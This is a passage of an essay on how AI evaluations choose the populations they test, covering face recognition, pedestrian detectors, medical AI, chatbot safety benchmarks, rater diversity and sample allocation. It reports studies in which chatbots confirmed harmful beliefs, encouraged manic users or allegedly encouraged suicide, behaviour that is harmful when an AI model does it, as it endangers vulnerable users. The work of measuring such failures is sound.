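The harm also depends on what people do with a face recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more representative set of faces would not have made anyone check the video. US regulators also banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive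 rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

### Pedestrian detection

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in a street image, and its miss rate is the share of people it fails to find. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. None of the sets recorded age, so the researchers labelled 20,115 pedestrians by hand as adults or children. Of these, 591 (2.9 percent) were children.

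In the latest version of the study, the detectors missed 43.89 percent of children on average and 23.75 percent of adults. Both groups were harder to detect in the dark:

| Miss rate | Adults, day | Children, day | Adults, night | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 18.8 percent | 41.3 percent | 37.7 percent | 63.2 percent |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5 percent | 25.6 percent | 6.8 percent | 33.8 percent |
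| PRNet | 34.8 percent | 56.9 percent | 72.6 percent | 93.0 percent |

In daylight, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate about 30 percentage points lower than PRNet's for both children and adults, but it still missed children more than five times as often as adults.

The night results for children are based on about 70 children. For Cascade R-CNN, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the rise in its miss rate from day to night could be due to chance. There is more evidence about women. During the day the detectors missed women and men equally often, but at night they missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men.

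The study's best-known result, a gap in miss rates by skin tone, disappeared when the study was revised. King's College London had publicised the result in August 2023 in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. An earlier version of the study gave average miss rates of 38.58 percent for people with darker skin and 31.05 percent for people with lighter skin, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of that gap, and each had supposedly missed exactly 38.78 percent of darker-skinned people. Across the other six detectors, the average gap was about a quarter of a percentage point.

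In the latest version, those two detectors missed only about 3 to 5 percent of darker-skinned people. The average gap shrank to 0.44 percentage points, with lighter-skinned people missed slightly more often. The original figures look like a calculation error. The revised night figures are 44.0 percent for darker skin and 47.2 percent for lighter skin, and the difference is not statistically significant, although the college had announced that the bias against darker-skinned people grew in poor light.

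Skin tone may still affect detection, since only one of the four image sets had skin-tone labels, and it included just 789 people with darker skin. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reported that research-grade systems were worse at detecting darker-skinned pedestrians, but it also relied on a single dataset. The evidence that detectors disadvantage children is much stronger. Every detector had a higher miss rate for children on every image set, and the difference was significant in 30 of 32 comparisons.

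#### Small, distant and partly hidden people

Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to fill small boxes in the image. A nearby child can occupy as many pixels as an adult farther away. If size explains most of the difference in miss rates between children and adults, a sharper camera may help children more than extra training images of them would. Testers could check this by comparing miss rates for children and adults who appear equally tall in the image.

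Li and colleagues also removed up to 80 percent of the adults from the test and found that the age gap remained. This result was almost certain, because the miss rate among children does not depend on how many adults are in the test. The check does not show whether training on more examples of children would help.

The test also left out the hardest cases, because the researchers labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall who had little or nothing in front of them. This made the labels more reliable but excluded distant children and children stepping out from behind parked cars. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, similarly notes that standard datasets lack age labels and often fail to represent children in varied conditions.

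A minimum height in pixels leaves a larger coverage gap for children than for adults, though it looks like a neutral rule about image quality. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a thermal driving dataset, calculates how tall people appear at 50 metres, the distance it gives for braking from 100 km/h. A child one metre tall would measure only about 12 to 23 pixels, depending on the camera. Li and colleagues used different cameras, so these numbers don't apply directly to their images. But with any camera, a one-metre child falls below the minimum at less than three fifths of the distance at which a 1.75-metre adult does.

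Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied how posture affects detection, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight arms. Side views are a particular concern because a person crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side. Hidden legs affected detection more than a hidden face. For Cascade R-CNN, at one common setting, a hidden knee raised the miss rate by almost 7 percentage points and a hidden eye by about 2.

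Rarity does not explain some of these differences well. About three quarters of the people in the images had straight arms, yet detectors missed them more often than people with bent arms. If detectors miss them because their outline is harder to distinguish from the background, adding more images of them would probably help little.

The gap in coverage is more basic for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues did not label disability because they judged it too hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents an outdoor dataset in which volunteers used wheelchairs, canes and walkers. Its nine categories include people pushing empty wheelchairs and people pushing occupied ones. Of the seven detection models the researchers compared, YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN did best. The dataset can be used to test a driving system on these groups,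 but the model comparison does not show how often any car on the road misses them. If the volunteers move differently from people who use a wheelchair every day, the dataset will also have a fidelity gap.

After a car detects a pedestrian, it still has to decide whether to yield, and that decision can be biased even if the detector misses no one. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether language models, including some that process images, reproduce racial and gender biases known from human drivers. An audit has to test the yielding decision itself, using pedestrians who differ only in the trait of interest.

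### Crash records of driverless cars

Research detectors work from single images, while a robotaxi combines several sensors over time, so the detectors' miss rates can't be read as the chance of a collision. Crash records reflect how the whole system performs. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reported 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93 percent fewer than the 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

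Waymo divides its results by city, severity and type of crash, but it groups all pedestrians together regardless of age or disability. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types among crashes that have occurred, not crash rates. Neither breakdown can show whether children or wheelchair users benefit as much as other pedestrians.

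An overall reduction of 93 percent could conceal a much smaller reduction for children. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the 93 expected crashes would have injured children, and four of the seven actual crashes did. The reduction would be about 57 percent for children and 96 percent for everyone else. Seven crashes are too few to estimate such differences reliably, so companies would probably have to pool their records or study near misses as well.

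In other research, Waymo (2024) used German crash investigations to model how badly a collision would injure a pedestrian or cyclist, taking account of age, sex and size relative to the vehicle. The models do not estimate whether the car hits some groups more often.

According to IIHS, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in 2026 after a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The case is a good reason to examine how the system behaves around children, but a single crash can't establish how often it injures them.

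### Skin disease, blood oxygen and chest X-rays

Buolamwini and Gebru noted in 2018 that an image classifier had matched experts at detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. But without test images labelled by skin colour, nobody could measure how well such a system worked on darker skin.

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested three algorithms on 656 images they had collected from Stanford clinics, with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. DeepDerm detected 69 percent of malignant cases on the lightest skin types but only 23 percent on the darkest. ModelDerm detected 41 percent and 12 percent, respectively. The third algorithm detected few cases on any skin type, so even equal detection rates across skin types would not have shown that it worked well.

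Further training on the new images closed the gap between light and dark skin, so the cause was largely poor coverage in the training data, which better sampling could fix. Dermatologists who judged the images by eye also did worse on dark skin, so a larger dataset labelled only by eye could have taught the algorithms the same mistakes.

An algorithm that works equally well on all skin tones can still lead to unequal care. In *Deep Learning-Aided Decision Support for Diagnosis of Skin Disease Across Skin Tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues had several hundred specialists and general practitioners diagnose skin disease from images. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Advice from a system designed to perform equally across skin tones made both groups more accurate overall, but it widened the general practitioners' accuracy gap between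 light and dark skin. Testing the algorithm alone would have missed this, no matter how many patients with dark skin the test included.

The problem is older than AI. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared their readings with blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed an acceptable 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients. US guidance from 2013 had asked for as few as two people with dark skin in a study of ten and judged accuracy across all participants together, so a device could pass even if it was tested on few people with dark skin and was less accurate for them. In 2025 the regulator proposed much larger and more varied studies.

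CheXzero is a model that learned to interpret chest X-rays from images and reports at one Boston hospital. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested it on five datasets from several parts of the world. It failed to diagnose disease in women and Black patients more often than board-certified radiologists did, and it did worst for groups such as Black women.

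Women are about half of the patients in such collections, so their absence can't explain the result. The model's internal representation of an X-ray also contained much information about the patient's demographic group. The model may have used that information as a shortcut, but the presence of the information doesn't prove that it did. Testing at other hospitals exposed the problem, but adding more hospitals to the training data would not necessarily remove it.

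### When the test measures the wrong outcome

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as additional nursing support and appointments. They compared its scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. Black patients were well represented, making up about 12 percent of the sample, close to their share of the US population.

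The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems used that prediction as a measure of need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so checking its cost predictions by race would have revealed little wrong. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients.

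At the score where patients were automatically identified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that selecting patients by health instead would raise the Black share of those identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Including more Black patients in the data would only have made the algorithm's estimates of the wrong outcome more precise. The developer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In their experiment, Black patients still had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, but the gap was 84 percent smaller.

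## Whom do safety tests of chatbots leave out?

A safety test of a chatbot consists only of text. Usually, a tester sends the model a message, the model replies once or a few times, and a grader checks the reply against a rubric, a written list of what counts as acceptable. The grader may be a person, but is now often another language model, known as an AI judge. The users in such a test exist only in the wording of the messages, so an auditor has to infer from that wording whom the test represents.

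### The user behind the prompt

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 81 percent test only for risks their makers defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts, and 79 percent rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Just 34 percent state which risks they leave out. Only five benchmarks address the category of known problems that includes unequal harm to vulnerable groups.

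Many of the prompts are written as if by a wrongdoer who openly asks for help with a crime. This is a reasonable way to test for misuse, where the person at risk is usually someone else, but it poorly represents users who are themselves at risk. The implied user in these tests writes fluent English, seems to be an adult in a steady state of mind, and leaves after a message or two.

Developers' own tests are broader, and developers publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. One of Anthropic's cards lists tests of single harmful requests, single harmless requests and longer exchanges, with separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes self-harm prompts that are clearly concerning, harmless or ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately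 to between 98.6 and 99.3 percent of the clearly concerning requests.

A newer model isn't always safer for these users. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the models responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It said it had largely addressed these problems by updating the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model) of claude.ai, its own chat service. Anthropic also found that the claude.ai instructions improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harm. But people also use these models through other companies' apps, which may not include the same instructions, so a good result on claude.ai doesn't represent the people who use those apps.

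An audit also needs to check who the users are in a "child safety" test. They could be adults who ask for material that endangers children, or children who ask for advice. A model could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

### Prompts in other languages

In 2025, government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, but within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English results.

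English was not always the safest language, since both models did worse on privacy in English than in at least one other language. The weakest results were for attempts to get around safeguards. In some languages, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they come from two models that are now old, and the institutes used a single run per language. They provide little evidence about whether the gap has narrowed in today's leading systems.

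The comparison of graders may stay useful for longer. An AI judge also scored the replies, and it disagreed with the human graders in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Those rates are about as large as the gap between English and the other languages, so a developer that relied on the judge alone could miss a real difference in safety or report one that did not exist. The judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave harmful content.

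Most of the test prompts were translated from English, and some kept English names or references that made little sense locally. A translated prompt shows how a model responds to an English speaker's question in Telugu, which may differ from what a Telugu speaker would ask. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture.

Speakers of the same language can belong to different populations. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse then no longer made sense as tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, makes the related point that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another.

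### A small share of 800 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The estimates appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with scores for an updated GPT-5 model. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the company's chief executive had put the number of weekly users at 800 million that month, which allows the percentages to be turned into people:

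| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 | Automated test score, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 | 27 percent | 92 percent |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 77 percent | 91 percent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 50 percent | 97 percent |

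The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of signs, so adding them up would overstate the total. The estimate of 560,000 counts people whose messages suggest psychosis or mania, whatever they came to ask about. Windows Central misread it as the number of people turning to the chatbot for mental health help.

With this many users, even rare failures affect many people. If ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to 1 percent of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, 12,000 people would receive one.

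The estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a detector wrongly flagged only one in every thousand users who had no suicidal plans, it would flag about 800,000 such people, equal to two thirds of the estimate. It could also miss people who hide their distress or express it in ways it does not recognise. The true number could therefore be well above or below 1.2 million.

A test that sampled 10,000 weekly users at random would include about seven who showed signs of psychosis or mania and 15 who showed signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI writes difficult test cases instead. It already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the tests it runs before releasing a model. It also built a set of long conversations likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent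 reliable on them.

Difficult cases are the right choice for finding failures, but they make the improvement in the table hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the new tests were built around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally. An older model is bound to score badly on a test built from its weak points, and almost any changed model would look better. Clinicians who compared the updated model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies. This comparison is better evidence of progress, though it also comes from OpenAI's own study.

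Yu and colleagues suggest connecting test scores with real use by multiplying how often a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make that request. For an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, this gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 messages, and about six times as many for hate speech. The calculation accounts for exposure, but not for how much worse one outcome is than the other. Refusal is also a doubtful measure of safety for self-harm requests, because a bare refusal may be the wrong reply to someone thinking of suicide.

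### Long conversations with people in crisis

Independent researchers have begun to test whole conversations, using language models to play vulnerable users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The six simulated users were a teenage boy and girl, two young adults, a middle-aged man and an elderly person, all with language and circumstances typical of Singapore. In half of the conversations the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half the user was making a plan.

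The researchers tested four general chatbots and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, which people use for friendship or role play. An AI judge flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as confirming a user's harmful beliefs or replacing professional care. The Gemini average below is calculated from the average for the four general chatbots.

| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful flags | Average flags per conversation |
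|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 58 to 95 percent | 12.0 to 17.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 65 to 100 percent | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 to 43 percent | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 to 23 percent | 2.1 and 1.4 |

Even the two safest products had at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations (48.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 46.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5). These results can be consistent with scores of around 99 percent on single requests, because a small error rate adds up over many replies, as it does over the many comparisons in a face recognition search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mishandled 1.3 percent of the clear-risk requests in Anthropic's test. At that rate, if errors were independent, 23 percent of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one error. The models and rubrics differ, so this figure is not a prediction for Liao and colleagues' test, but it shows that a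 score for single replies is a poor guide to safety in a long conversation.

Errors are probably not independent, since Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* that replies became more concerning as conversations went on. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky action. Each of nine chatbots then had three conversations of up to ten turns with every user.

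Among users with mental health problems, the chatbots behaved worst with those who showed psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They behaved better with simulated users who wanted the same things but had no mental health problem, so a test with only healthy users would have made them look safer. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

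Some of the harm came from behaviour most people would call kind. Agreement and encouragement may help someone nervous about a job interview, but they can strengthen the conviction of a manic user who has barely slept and has an urgent plan. Testers using a rubric for openly harmful statements would miss this.

Neither study measures how often chatbots harm real people. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to provoke failures, so some of the rise over a conversation may come from persistent pressure. Liao and colleagues had six experts review the rubric's definitions, but their review did not check whether the AI judge applied them correctly. Their main comparison also pools all six users for each product, so it doesn't show whether teenagers fared worse than adults, which matters most for an audit of minors' safety.

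Liao and colleagues cite a BBC report that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old boy in Florida to kill himself, and a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. A lawsuit presents one side's account, and a court may reject its claims about what caused a death. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots and children is not a finding of harm either. Such cases are still a good reason to add similar conversations to a test, because a tester can check how a chatbot behaves without knowing who was legally responsible.

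### The same reply, judged for different people

A chatbot's advice to skip meals to lose weight may do little harm to one person but great harm to someone with an eating disorder. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls a reply "user-specific unsafe" if it is safe for the general population but dangerous for a particular group. Crash testers face the same problem when they choose the age on which to base a chest injury limit.

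*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in each field wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated. An AI judge then scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client.

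Without a profile, the judge typically gave the replies a score of 5, or "safe". When the profile described a highly vulnerable client, the score for the same replies fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For low-vulnerability clients, it stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. Medium vulnerability lowered the score by about a point for health advice but hardly at all for financial advice.

Users can only partly solve this by describing their situation. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. Choosing better facts would not have helped much. In the health questions, the five facts users said they would be most likely to mention overlapped almost entirely with the five that professionals considered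 most relevant.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts. A judge that has just read a list of someone's hardships might lower its score even if the advice was suitable. Having financial advisers and doctors score a sample of the replies would show how much of the drop is real. Still, a drop is plausible, and it appeared with all three chatbots in both fields.

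Each chatbot in this study also had to answer in a single reply. A careful adviser would often ask about debts or medication first, but a good question earns little credit in a single-reply test.

*GrandGuard* (2026) applies the idea to older adults. People rated how serious the harm to older adults would be if a chatbot mishandled each of 13 types of risk. The researchers included more unsafe prompts for the types rated more serious, which seems better than including the same number for every type, although the ratings depend on who gave them.

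### Graders as a second population

Someone has to decide which replies are harmful, either by grading them or by writing the rubric for an AI judge. These people are a second population in the test, and auditors should check whom they represent.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. In each, the person had tried to provoke an unsafe reply within five turns. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters in three age groups, and later removed 19 raters for poor-quality work.

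A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the raters' majority view in 34 percent of cases. The expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe in 30 percent of all conversations, while the reverse happened in 4 percent. The same chatbot would therefore get quite different safety scores depending on whether the expert or the raters graded it.

Majority voting can also create a scoring gap by hiding the view of a whole group of raters. Of the 104 raters who remained, 23 were Black. If all of them considered a conversation unsafe and everyone else considered it safe, the majority label would be "safe", even though 22 percent of raters had called it unsafe.

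Even removing careless raters can change the makeup of the rater pool. The quality check excluded 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. Those numbers are too small to show a bias, but they are a reason to report who was removed. One warning sign of carelessness was giving every conversation the same label, but a rater who did so might have been expressing a sincere view. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate real disagreement from error.

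*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a more international group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and rated the replies from "terrible" to "perfect". The ratings measure quality rather than harm, but they show how the choice of raters affects how the models rank. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

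The researchers also simulated choosing a model. They repeatedly let a sample of people pick the model with the best average rating, then measured how well it suited everyone else. When only men chose, the model tended to be worse for people who were not men. Judged only by the average rating across the US population, a sample of 100 White Americans chose better than a representative sample of 100 Americans, but its choices left people who were not White worse off.

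In the US sample, no model was the first choice in more than 45 percent of the conversations in which it appeared. Participants had to be adults who spoke English, which excluded children and people who don't speak English.

Later studies also find differences in how groups rate harm. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, men rated replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares ratings from members of the group a statement targets with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders sometimes missed harm that members saw, and sometimes saw harm where members saw none. Typical ratings differed most for statements about Asian people, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

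The main benefit of a more diverse panel is that testers can see who disagrees and about what, though such a panel doesn't always find more harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, asked raters separately how harmful an image was to them and how harmful other people would find it. If a rubric mixes these two questions, raters may end up guessing at a stranger's reaction.

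Experts also disagree when they rate chatbot replies. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other in 71 to 77 percent of cases. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, two clinicians' scores for the same replies correlated at only 0.41, while a clinician's scores and the AI judge's correlated at 0.49. The researchers reasonably conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician, but the low correlation between clinicians also shows how unreliable a single clinician's rating is.

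### What a developer can know about its users

Developers reply that they cannot always tell who needs protection. OpenAI says that conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide are rare and hard to detect, and that catching more of them means accepting more false alarms. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes how the company sends conversations that show signs of acute distress to a model it considers better suited to them. This helps only users whose distress is visible in the conversation.

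Privacy limits what else a company can do. To learn that a user is 14, in debt or recovering from an eating disorder, the company would have to ask, infer it from past conversations or collect records many people would not want it to hold. A wrong guess could, for example, lead it to restrict an adult as if they were a child. Researchers face a similar limit. Kempermann and colleagues note that realistic tests would need access to real conversations, and suggest that users could donate theirs, although volunteers might not be typical.

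Although these are good reasons why a chatbot may fail to adapt to a particular user, they are weaker reasons for leaving that kind of user out of a test, because a tester can write a 14-year-old's messages without identifying a real child. The tester can also give the grader details of the user's circumstances that the chatbot doesn't have, as Kempermann and colleagues did, to find out how much harm the missing information could cause.

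Safety tests for minors should measure separately whether the product recognises them and whether the model then applies the right limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model applies age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor. A 14-year-old benefits only if the product knows or correctly guesses their age. If it recognised 80 percent of minors and applied the right limits to 95 percent of those, it would protect 76 percent of minors. A test that tells the model the user's age measures only the 95 percent, which is how often the model applies the right limits to minors it knows about.

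## How should an evaluation choose its reference population?

A tester can write messages from a 14-year-old, a person in debt or a speaker of Telugu, but someone has to run and grade every case, so each added group leaves less of the budget for the rest. Take again the example in which group A is 98 percent of people and has a failure rate of 0.5 percent, while group B is 2 percent and has a failure rate of 15 percent. Suppose the tester can afford 1,000 cases. How many should come from B depends on the question the test has to answer:

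| Rule | Question it answers | Cases from B |
|---|---|---|
| Population share | How often does the system fail a random person? | 20 |
| Share of exposure | How often does it fail in a random encounter? | 58, if B meets the hazard three times as often |
| Expected harm | Where does most of the harm fall? | 380 |
| Equal precision | How well does it serve each group? | 500, with equal numbers |
| Worst-off group | Does any group fare unacceptably badly? | Enough to compare B with a fixed limit |
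| Extreme cases | Does it still work in the hardest conditions? | Depends on which cases are hardest |

Testers can mix these rules. In defending Euro NCAP's new frontal tests, Ellway and colleagues argue from population share, pointing out that more people are close in size to the mid-sized body than to the small or large one. They also cite older people's higher risk and add a deliberate worst case.

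### Splitting 1,000 cases between two groups

Each case ends in success or failure, so the results within group $g$ have a standard deviation of $s_g = \sqrt{r_g(1-r_g)}$, where $r_g$ is the group's failure rate. That is 0.071 for A and 0.357 for B. Suppose the tester draws $n_g$ cases from each group and weights the results by the population shares $p_g$. The standard error of the overall failure rate, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is then

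$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A^2 s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{p_B^2 s_B^2}{n_B}} .$$

Sampling by population share gives 980 cases to A and 20 to B. The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934) showed how to do better. Moving a case from A to B shrinks the second term and enlarges the first, and at the best split the two changes cancel out. This happens when $p_A s_A / n_A = p_B s_B / n_B$, so each group's number of cases should be proportional to its share times its standard deviation:

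$$n_B = 1000 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.357}{0.98 \times 0.071 + 0.02 \times 0.357} \approx 94 .$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, although *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits Tchuprow with deriving it in a 1923 paper that other statisticians discovered only after Neyman published his.

Neyman allocation minimises the error of the overall figure, but an auditor may instead need a precise estimate of the gap between A and B, to judge whether the system treats B worse. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best split for estimating this gap depends only on the groups' standard deviations, not on their population shares. In the example, this split gives B 835 cases.

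"Equal precision" is ambiguous. Giving each group 500 cases is simple and requires no guess about failure rates, but B's standard error would be about five times A's because B's results vary more. Equal standard errors would take 962 cases from B, leaving only 38 for A, and the system would probably not fail on any of those 38. Making each standard error the same percentage of its group's failure rate would take only 28 cases from B.

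| Cases from B | Rule | Standard error, everyone (percentage points) | Standard error, group B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Population share | 0.27 | 7.98 |
| 94 | Neyman allocation | 0.24 | 3.68 |
| 380 | Expected harm | 0.28 | 1.83 |
| 500 | Equal numbers | 0.31 | 1.60 |
| 835 | Best estimate of the gap | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| 962 | Equal standard errors | 1.12 | 1.15 |

With 20 cases, B's measured failure rate has an 18 percent chance of being 5 percent or lower. Raising the number to 380 removes most of that uncertainty and leaves the overall estimate nearly as precise as under proportional sampling. A developer therefore can't easily defend proportional sampling as necessary for the overall estimate.

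Another approach is to set a maximum error for each group and find the cheapest sample that stays within those limits. Keeping B's standard error to 2 percentage points would take about 320 cases. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) applies this idea to a survey of incomes in Connecticut, with targets for the whole state and for each ethnic group. Stricter limits raise the cost, so someone still has to decide how much to spend on precision for each group.

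### Exposure, harm and the worst-off group

Exposure shares are better than population shares when some people encounter the hazard more often than others. But danger can also reduce exposure. A wheelchair user who avoids a junction because drivers don't stop there will not appear in its traffic count. A tester who relies on that count will conclude that wheelchair users hardly matter there.

Frequency can also be a poor guide to harm. Ellway and colleagues cite research in which rollovers made up less than 10 percent of car accidents with severe injuries but caused about 25 percent of occupants' serious injuries. A tester using expected harm would multiply exposure by the chance and severity of injury, which would give rollovers more weight than their frequency alone would.

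In the two-group example, B suffers 300 of every 790 failures, or 38 percent, which gives the 380 cases. If each failure hurt members of B twice as badly as members of A, B's share of the harm would be 55 percent. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) derives a related result for the data used to fit a model. An efficient split gives more observations to groups with noisier outcomes and to groups that count for more in the planner's objective. Deciding how much each group counts is an ethical judgement, even though it is used to set sample sizes.

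Choosing a reference population by expected harm treats unmeasured harm as zero. Before Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, a tester who relied on known failures would have had no reason to include darker-skinned women in a test of face analysis. Every plausible group should therefore get a minimum number of cases, however little harm to it has been recorded.

Focusing on the worst-off group makes sense when every group's failure rate must stay within some limit. It can mislead when a tester compares many small samples and picks the worst. Suppose the system fails 5 percent of the time for every group, and the tester draws 20 cases from each of 20 groups. There is a 79 percent chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 15 percent or more. The tester should draw new cases from that group before concluding anything.

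### When the failure rates are guesses

Neyman allocation requires knowing, before the test, the failure rates that the test is meant to measure. Neyman recommended using a preliminary enquiry to estimate the variation, as researchers in Warsaw had done for a survey of Polish workers. He also warned that a wrong adjustment can produce a larger error than proportional sampling. He thought proportional sampling was the best general advice for surveys whose use nobody could predict.

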